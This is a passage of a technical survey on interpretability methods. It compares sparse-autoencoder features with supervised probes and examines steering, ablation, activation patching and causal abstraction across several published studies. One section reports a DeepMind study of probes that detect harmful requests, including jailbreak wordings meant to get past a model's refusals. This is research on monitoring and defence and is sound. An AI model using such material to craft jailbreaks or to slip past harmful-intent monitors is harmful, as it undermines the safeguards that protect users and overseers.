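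## Do dictionary features and supervised probes agree?

Random baselines show how easily a meaningless feature can pass a test, but not whether a particular feature tracks its concept. Researchers can check that by comparing the feature with a probe, which they train very differently. If a "deception" feature and a deception probe pick out the same texts, their agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of either training method. In practice the two often disagree, and finding out which is wrong takes further work.

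### Directions, inputs and restricted probes

The simplest comparison is to compute the cosine similarity between the probe's weight vector and each feature's direction, then find the closest match. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports best-match cosines of 0.51 to 0.84 when the directions for 17 concepts are compared with features from the Gemma Scope dictionaries. These values are far above chance, but a feature with a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26 per cent (0.51²) of the squared length of the concept's direction.

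A probe and a dictionary feature can have different directions even when both are correct. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to an activation, and an unrelated signal adds varying amounts of (0, 1). The best probe uses (1, 0), which ignores the unrelated signal, while the feature's correct decoder direction is (1, 1). The cosine similarity between them is 0.71. The better comparison is therefore between the probe and the feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active.

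Researchers can also compare the inputs that a feature and a probe flag. They treat an active feature as a "yes" and compute its precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and its recall (the share of texts containing the concept that it flags). F1 combines the two. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores features this way on artificial data with 16,384 known features, so the right answers are certain. For a real model, researchers have to get the answers from labels.

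Finally, researchers can use sparse probing, which trains a probe on one feature or several. If one feature does as well as a full probe, the dictionary has isolated something close to the concept, but matching the full probe often takes more features. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that 498 features identified parts of speech about as well as the full dictionary, and that 12 per cent of them served more than one part of speech. Because dictionaries with random directions also score fairly well on sparse probing, a good score is weak evidence for any one feature.

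### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared dictionary features with supervised probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. For the dictionary probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on those. They trained five ordinary methods, including a linear probe, on the raw activations. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

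With so many tasks, some dictionary probes will score best by chance. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the best method on validation data and applies it to new data, and tested whether adding dictionary probes to the options raised the final score. Where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared one dictionary probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

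| Condition | What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Dictionary probes chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No meaningful average gain |
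| Covariate shift | New kinds of text, on eight tasks | Ordinary linear probe better overall |

Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 datasets, the share won by dictionary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also use every token. The team had wanted dictionaries to win, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared when compared with stronger baselines.

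In the tests on new kinds of text, one task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. Removing features with irrelevant descriptions helped the dictionary probe only a little, so the main problem was that the relevant features were too narrow. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tried a different way of training dictionaries and reduced the gap on eight shifted datasets, but probes on raw activations still did better.

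### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025 on a single task, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for a word count. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training set.

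An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single dictionary features could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, and it did nearly perfectly on fresh prompts of the same kinds but noticeably worse on the new kinds. The team had expected it to do better than the linear probe on the new kinds, because a probe with few features should have less room to learn accidental cues. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap.

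The dictionary's reconstruction also lost useful information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when the test prompts were familiar, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds. A dictionary can therefore appear to preserve a concept if researchers test it only on familiar kinds of prompts.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The dictionary may lack the relevant features or have learned distorted versions of them. It may also represent accidental cues just as well as real ones. The team suspects a mixture of these. Because of this result and other groups' negative findings, it made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

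Discussing the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalise better, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well the dictionary decomposed the activations. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap meant that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts. Marks is right that the result doesn't show which explanation is correct, but it does show that no single feature in these dictionaries should be labelled "harmful intent" as the team defined it.

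### A feature for "starts with S" that misses "short"

The cause of a disagreement is easier to find when the concept has an exact definition. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and asked it for the first letter of single-token words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word and selected the dictionary feature whose encoder vector was closest to the probe. They then compared the two on held-out words. On average, no Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probes.

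One feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A different feature, which was active only on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activity on "short" was about five times the main feature's usual level. It therefore added about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the main feature usually did.

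To test whether the model relied on this, the team set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from that feature, zeroing the rest of it had no significant effect. So the model's answer depended on the direction the probe had found, and the disagreement over "short" is evidence against labeling the main feature "starts with S".

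This is absorption, and Chanin and colleagues prove that sparsity encourages it. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation is $s + t$ on "short" and $s$ on other words starting with S. Now consider two features with these encoder and decoder vectors, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1:

$$w_1 = s - \delta t,\quad d_1 = s, \qquad w_2 = t,\quad d_2 = t + \delta s$$

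On other S words, only feature 1 is active, with activity 1. On "short", feature 1 has activity $1-\delta$ and feature 2 has activity 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$$

This is exact for any $\delta$, but the total activity on "short" is $2-\delta$. Raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 halves that total and turns off the "starts with S" feature on that word. If the penalty also counts the length of each direction, as in the Claude dictionaries, it still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

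In simulations with four known directions, dictionaries recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one direction occurred only alongside another. Absorption was sometimes partial when the strength of the general concept varied. The general concept's feature could then stay weakly active on the specific cases, at 0.22 instead of 1, and become inactive when the concept was weaker than usual.

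When the main feature misses a word, the miss counts as absorption only if other features supply the missing information. Otherwise, the information is absent from the reconstruction. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature is active on seven of ten words that start with S, so its recall is 70 per cent. Other features supply the information for the remaining three, so absorption is 30 per cent. Chanin and colleagues use a stricter measure. They count a word only if the main features are inactive, the probe is correct, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest ablation effect. This measure probably underestimates absorption, and it stops working after layer 17 because the model has by then moved the information from the word's position to the position where it produces its answer.

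The team found absorption in every dictionary it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 features absorbed 22 to 32 per cent of words when 20 to 40 features were active per token, but no TopK dictionary with 160 or more active features absorbed over 2.4 per cent. This supports the realists' view that a tight limit on active features causes much of the damage. However, in Chanin and colleagues' tests, first-letter features in dictionaries with many active features had high recall but low precision, so they also responded to words starting with other letters.

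### Texts that ought to activate a feature

Most concepts have no list of correct answers, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall without labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. They did not give the model a description of the feature, so an inaccurate description could not affect the result.

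In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million features, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The model that wrote the new texts did not cause these failures. Human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it.

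Those 82 features are only about 6 per cent of the interpretable ones, but the test left out rare features and those that need a long context. Average sensitivity also fell with dictionary size, from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption, showed the same decline.

A feature can have high sensitivity in this sense and still miss part of its concept, because the new texts resemble ones that already activate it. The English "living room" feature could score perfectly without ever responding to French, and the "starts with S" feature could score well if the new texts happened not to include "short". A probe with independent labels can reveal these gaps.

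### Which tool is at fault?

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are about bridges, and that a researcher compares a "bridge" feature with a bridge probe:

| | Texts flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Probe | 240 | 95 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The feature and the probe have nearly equal F1 scores, although they make opposite errors. Overall agreement is misleading too. If the probe also flags 38 of the 40 texts that the feature flags, the two agree on 796 of the 1,000 texts, but a tool that never flagged anything would agree with the feature on 960.

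When the feature is active, the text is almost certainly about a bridge. When it is inactive, the chance of a bridge falls only from 10 to 6.5 per cent (62 of 960). This supports a claim that the feature responds to some kinds of bridge, perhaps famous ones. Examining the 62 missed texts would show whether the feature is narrow or whether other features have absorbed the rest. The probe is much better at ruling out bridges, since only 5 of the 760 texts it leaves unflagged are about them. Its success supports a claim that the activations contain information correlated with bridges. But if most of its 145 false alarms are about rivers, it may have learned to detect rivers instead.

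Part of the contrast comes from the probe's threshold. The researcher can raise it until the probe also flags only 40 texts. If the probe's precision then matches the feature's, the two may be detecting much the same thing. If the probe still flags texts about rivers, it has learned a correlate.

Probes often learn correlates of the concept they are meant to detect. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, a feature active mainly on punctuation distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. A linear probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues found that a question-mark feature was among the best at separating harmless from harmful prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this imbalance before training their probes, so the dictionary helped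 make the probe's near-perfect score possible.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe is computing the answer itself. The researcher gives each word a random label, which the model cannot have computed, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones can memorise labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. But control tasks do not detect spurious cues. A probe too limited to learn random labels can still find full stops, for example, because they are present in the text.

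Sometimes the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with a standard grammaticality dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote far better than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. A researcher who trusted the labels would have counted these disagreements as the feature's errors.

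In other cases, the model may not represent the concept as a single unit. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a physics model that analyses neutrino detections, a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the paper's tests for that quantity. Both results could be right, because the probe could combine all 256 numbers in the activation, and such errors could easily have several causes.

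One commenter on the DeepMind post applied this idea to harmful intent. The model might have its own concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", that almost matches the human one. A good dictionary would find the model's concept, while the probe would learn the one in the labels. The probe would then score higher on the labelled test, even though the dictionary feature explained the model better. The commenter suggested testing whether the feature or the probe better predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. This test would also help decide the bridge case, because the model's behaviour does not depend on the researcher's labels.

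### Agreement on shared texts

Agreement is weaker evidence when both tools depend on the same texts. Dictionaries are trained without labels, but researchers usually pick the matching feature by searching for the one that best separates the probe's labelled examples. Among 131,000 features, the search may well find one that responds to a quirk of those examples, as it did with the punctuation feature. If the probe relies on the same quirk, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to the concept.

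Training the dictionary on the probe's texts also makes the two methods less independent. Shi and colleagues describe tests on GPT-2 Small with a task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Dictionaries trained only on sentences from the task came close to directions that researchers had built from labels. Dictionaries trained on general text did worse on every test, though they also received less tuning. The task sentences may have given the dictionary better coverage of the relevant concepts. But if the texts vary in only a few ways, the dictionary has little else to reconstruct, and its features will tend to match the labels whether or not the model treats those properties as units in general use.

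However, training a dictionary and a probe on the same texts does not guarantee that they will agree. Smith and colleagues added the probe's training prompts to the dictionary's training data and saw no clear improvement on new kinds of prompt.

Dictionary features and supervised probes can also fail on the same inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) withheld certain combinations of concepts during training and found that linear probes and sparse autoencoders could both fail on those combinations. If every blue shape in the training texts is a square, a "blue" feature and a "blue" probe may agree on every training text but both miss a blue circle. It is better to choose the feature on one set of texts, train the probe on another, and compare them on a third set in which the concept and its usual companions occur separately.

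### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that dictionaries are useful for finding concepts researchers haven't named in advance, even though probes are more accurate and take less compute in these comparisons. Dictionaries lost in experiments, including those in the AxBench benchmark, where the tool had to detect or act on a concept the researcher had already named. They succeeded when researchers used them to discover concepts, such as those that predict engagement with news headlines or those a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

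The proposal also explains why dictionary features do worse than probes at detecting concepts. A dictionary's reconstruction of an activation contains no more information than the activation itself, and usually less, so a probe trained on the activation has an advantage. But training a probe requires labelled examples, which people can only provide for concepts they have already thought of.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found the punctuation cue without a dictionary, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at what activated it most. That method finds only the one direction the probe has learned, while a dictionary offers many features to inspect. Marks thinks dictionaries are also useful when a researcher knows about a spurious cue but has no data that isolates it, because the researcher can remove the features that seem to represent the cue. In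 the example Marks gives, though, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

On this view, the negative results count against treating a feature as a reliable detector just because its top examples fit a label, but not against using a dictionary to suggest concepts. Once a dictionary suggests a concept, a researcher can label new examples and train a probe to see how much of the concept the feature misses.

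## Do steering and ablation show that the model uses a concept?

When a feature and a probe give conflicting results about a concept, the model's behaviour can help researchers decide between them. They change the activation along the proposed direction and observe how the output changes, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But an output can change for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works, so one intervention rarely settles whether the model uses the concept.

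### Three findings that can come apart

An intervention can support any of three findings:

- Sufficiency: pushing the activation along a direction changes the output in the expected way.
- Necessity: removing the direction impairs the behaviour.
- Ordinary use: when nobody intervenes, the model's computation runs through the direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that shows the difference. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers, and combines them into an output $y$:

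$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, but the three hidden numbers behave very differently:

| Hidden number | Carries $x$ | Pushing it changes the output | Setting it to zero changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Yes | No | No |
| $h_2$ | No | Yes | No |
| $h_3$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model normally uses only $h_3$. A probe could read $x$ perfectly from $h_1$, and steering $h_2$ would have a reliable effect, even though $h_2$ is always zero unless someone changes it.

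Ablation can also mislead because a number can be necessary for the output without carrying any information about $x$. Suppose the network also multiplied its output by a fourth number that was always 1. Setting that number to zero would make every output zero, but replacing it with its average value would change nothing. This is why many researchers ablate with averages instead of zeros.

### How well dictionary features steer

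*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionary features with simpler methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, it used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

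In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations towards the concept. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. The team chose the strength of each push on half of the instructions and reported scores for the other half. These are averages over the four layers:

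| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
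| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting does best, but this is weak evidence about representation, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. More relevantly, the methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the dictionary features, and choosing dictionary features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. One reason may be that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation, as in the earlier example with (1, 0) and (1, 1). The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

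Poor labels explain part of the low steering score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags on posts from the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange. With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA, though still below prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result doesn't show how well typical features steer. Feature splitting may also weaken single features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer, and that adding split features could help.

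### Features that detect and features that drive

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer another explanation for weak steering. They distinguish input features, which mainly track the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes next. To score a feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if the model converted it straight into a prediction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

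They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8, which was active on "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When they steered strongly with it, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81, and steering moderately with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

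Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B without the features that had low output scores. The average rose from 0.19 in the original benchmark to 0.55 in layer 20, and from 0.14 to 0.47 in layer 31. Much of that gain did not come from the filtering, since their rerun without it scored 0.29 in layer 20 and 0.39 in layer 31. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features they selected without the output score steered nearly as well as those they selected with it.

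An input feature may supply information that later layers combine with a lot of other information, so a weak steering effect does not show that the model does not use the feature. An output feature near the end of the model may only raise the probability of "hair" and related words. In that case, successful steering is good evidence that the feature affects word choice, but weak evidence that the model reasons with a concept of hair.

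### Layer, strength and context

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how far steering results generalise by repeating Anthropic's kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with public dictionaries for all 32 layers. The basic result held. When they turned up a coffee feature in layer 18, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often did little. The late-layer result fits poorly with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found there, but the two teams used different models and scales of steering strength, so the conflict may not be real.

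Steering did not always produce the intended concept, and the result could change unexpectedly with strength. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. Another coffee feature produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to fail. A pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength tested.

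These are selected examples, each from a single random seed, and the model chose its words partly at random. Almost any small disturbance might have changed its output from baseball to soccer, so the tennis result needs a comparison with steering in random directions. The examples show that a researcher who reports only the steering strength that worked omits important evidence.

Steering can also help correct a feature's label. A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote about a casket when they turned the feature strongly down. The feature's activity and its effect on the output both suggest that it concerns the letters "coff".

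Large pushes can create activations that no text would produce. The network still computes an output from them, but that output may reveal little about how it normally works. In AxBench, stronger pushes steadily reduced how well every method's answers followed the instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend steering with dictionary features, call it "an exercise in *controlled* damage". Strong clamping is a reasonable way to discover a possible effect, but showing that the model ordinarily uses the concept requires finding the effect at ordinary activation strengths.

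### Needed, but without a fixed effect

Ablation removes activity that is already there, so it avoids large pushes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used it on three kinds of dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model has to find one of the pairs in a new list and give its label. The team selected features that were active on nearly all examples of a task, whatever the words.

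Removing nine such features from the TopK dictionary cut the model's accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine random features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 per cent, averaged over 20 random choices. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, though the smallest difference was only 2.6 percentage points (95.7 against 98.3 per cent). This is good evidence that the sets are necessary, but it does not show that each feature in them is necessary.

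Hoang and colleagues then asked whether a feature has the same effect each time. They removed one feature at a time in many contexts and recorded the change $\Delta$ in the model's scores for every possible next token. For $n$ contexts, they averaged the cosine similarity between every pair of changes:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the output the same way. Only 3 of the 239 features selected for tasks of this kind had such a consistent effect. Among the features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 25 of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts had one. Most features fitted none of the team's categories, so the exact shares depend on the team's thresholds. All the results come from one layer of one model.

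Steering a feature may have inconsistent effects even when the model needs that feature. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" when the word is "apple" and of "car" when it is "car". No fixed intervention would reproduce its effect in both cases. Failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, especially if the feature supports an operation rather than a topic.

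### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Steering and ablation usually test whether a direction affects the model's output. To test what the direction contributes, researchers can use an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, the researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

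Causal abstraction applies the same method to a complete hypothesis about how a network solves a task. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks that swapping values has the same result in both. Suppose a network adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $P = a + b$, stores $P$ along some direction, and then adds $c$. The test has four steps:

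1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 2 and 3, for which the total is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 6 and 5, for which $P$ is 10, and record the activation's value along the direction.
3. Work out what the algorithm would give for the base input if $P$ were 10. The answer is 10 + 3 = 13.
4. Run the network on the base input again with the recorded value in place, and see whether it outputs 13.

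Other hypotheses about the direction predict other outputs:

| What the direction stores | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 13 |
| $a$ only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $b$ only | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| The final total | 15 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 |

Steering could not easily separate the first four rows, because pushing the direction upwards would raise the total in every case. The share of input pairs for which the network gives the predicted output is the interchange accuracy. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the swap itself is

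$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\, v$$

so everything in the base activation that is perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A successful swap can still be misleading. In the tiny network from the start of this section, suppose we swap along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$, which the output ignores, with $h_2$, which is zero for every input. Swapping from $x = 5$ into $x = 3$ turns the hidden numbers from (3, 0, 3) into (4, 1, 3). The output is now 2·1 + 3 = 5, as if $v$ carried $x$. But $h_3$, on which the output normally depends, is still 3. The difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs changed the output by activating $h_2$, a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

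Ablation gives the same false impression. Removing $v$ from (3, 0, 3) leaves (1.5, −1.5, 3) and reduces the output to 0, as removing $h_3$ would. So $v$ passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity even though the network doesn't use it to compute the output. One warning sign is that the network never produces vectors like (4, 1, 3) or (1.5, −1.5, 3) without intervention.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, write a signal in layers 7 and 8 that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to pick the other name.

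The team ran two searches for the direction whose swap best reversed the signal. One was inside the feedforward network of layer 8, where the earlier research had found no significant contribution, and the other was in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

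| Swapped part | Reduction in preference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feedforward layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. When the team removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared, whereas the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect.

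In a 2024 reply, researchers including Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger, who had worked on the search method, argued that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first argument has some merit. Makelov and colleagues note that, in the tiny network, a different choice of axes makes the illusory direction the faithful one. But in GPT-2, a change of axes would have to mix separate components of the model. Swapping the whole feedforward layer also failed to reverse the signal, and this evidence against the direction does not depend on how the layer is divided.

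### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the addition example, the researcher matched $P$ to a single direction. The definition of causal abstraction also allows the match to use a nonlinear function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this function can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the Mary and John task, although such models cannot solve the task.

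The reason is that a sufficiently complex function can act as a lookup table. From the two activations in the addition example, it could identify the inputs as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 6, 5), compute the algorithm's answer, 13, and return any activation that makes the network output 13. The swap would succeed, but the function that was supposed to describe the network would have done the addition itself.

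Allowing only directions or small flat subspaces removes most of this freedom, but it assumes that the model stores the concept linearly, which may be false for concepts that lie on curves. It also does not prevent every error, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a linear search. Whichever matches researchers allow, they can run the same search on a network with random weights. If that network does as well, the interchange accuracy is not evidence about what training produced.

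### The same output by another mechanism

Researchers sometimes replace part of a model with a simpler network and study that instead. One such replacement is a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a replacement behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

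Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how easily a replacement can meet only the weaker standard. The original network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists learned this method. Olah then made one list, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a separate feature for that list, because activating one feature is sparser than activating three, even though the original network has no such feature.

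Suppose the memorised feature adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three outputs, and that no other feature is active. For (1, 1, 1), the transcoder correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.8, 1, 1), it gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), whereas the original network gives (0.8, 1, 1). The transcoder no longer treats the numbers separately, but comparing only the outputs of whole layers on the training data would not have revealed this, because the transcoder and the original network agree on those data.

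Olah's remedy is to penalise the transcoder when its outputs respond to small changes in each input differently from those of the model it imitates. In the toy problem, this removed the memorised feature, although some other features stayed slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as an informal note with low confidence throughout. A toy problem cannot show how common such errors are in language models, but this one does show that reproducing a model's behaviour does not establish how the model produces it.

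### What a good demonstration of use contains

Experiments on the name-position signal in GPT-2 come close to fully showing that the model uses it. They swap in values from real sentences, so the changes stay within a normal range of sizes. Researchers also know which heads write the signal and which read it. Makelov and colleagues used this to compute the direction that most shifts the reading heads' attention from one name to the other. Swapping values along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 111.5 per cent, although they had not optimised the direction for its effect on the answer.

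The effect should also be selective, as in the causal-editing test that changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the city's language unchanged. A general loss of fluency or accuracy suggests that the intervention damaged the model.

Harding's advice to compare an intervention with random changes of the same size applies here too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it first writes out its reasoning. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the model's answer. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, even when the sets were matched for the size of the change. But removing the same number of the most strongly active features did slightly more damage than removing the shared ones, so choosing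 features by strength identified important ones at least as well as choosing shared features did. High overlap between the features active in the two cases raised the chance of an above-average effect only from about 50 to 54 per cent.

Researchers should choose the direction, strength and predicted effect before testing new inputs, and should include some inputs where the intervention ought to have no effect. The funeral sentence is an example, because a feature for coffee should have made no difference there.

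Tracing a signal's path through the model allows stricter predictions. If the position signal affects the answer only through the heads in layers 9 to 11, swapping the signal while holding those heads at their original values should not change the answer. If the answer still changes, the signal has another route that the explanation leaves out.

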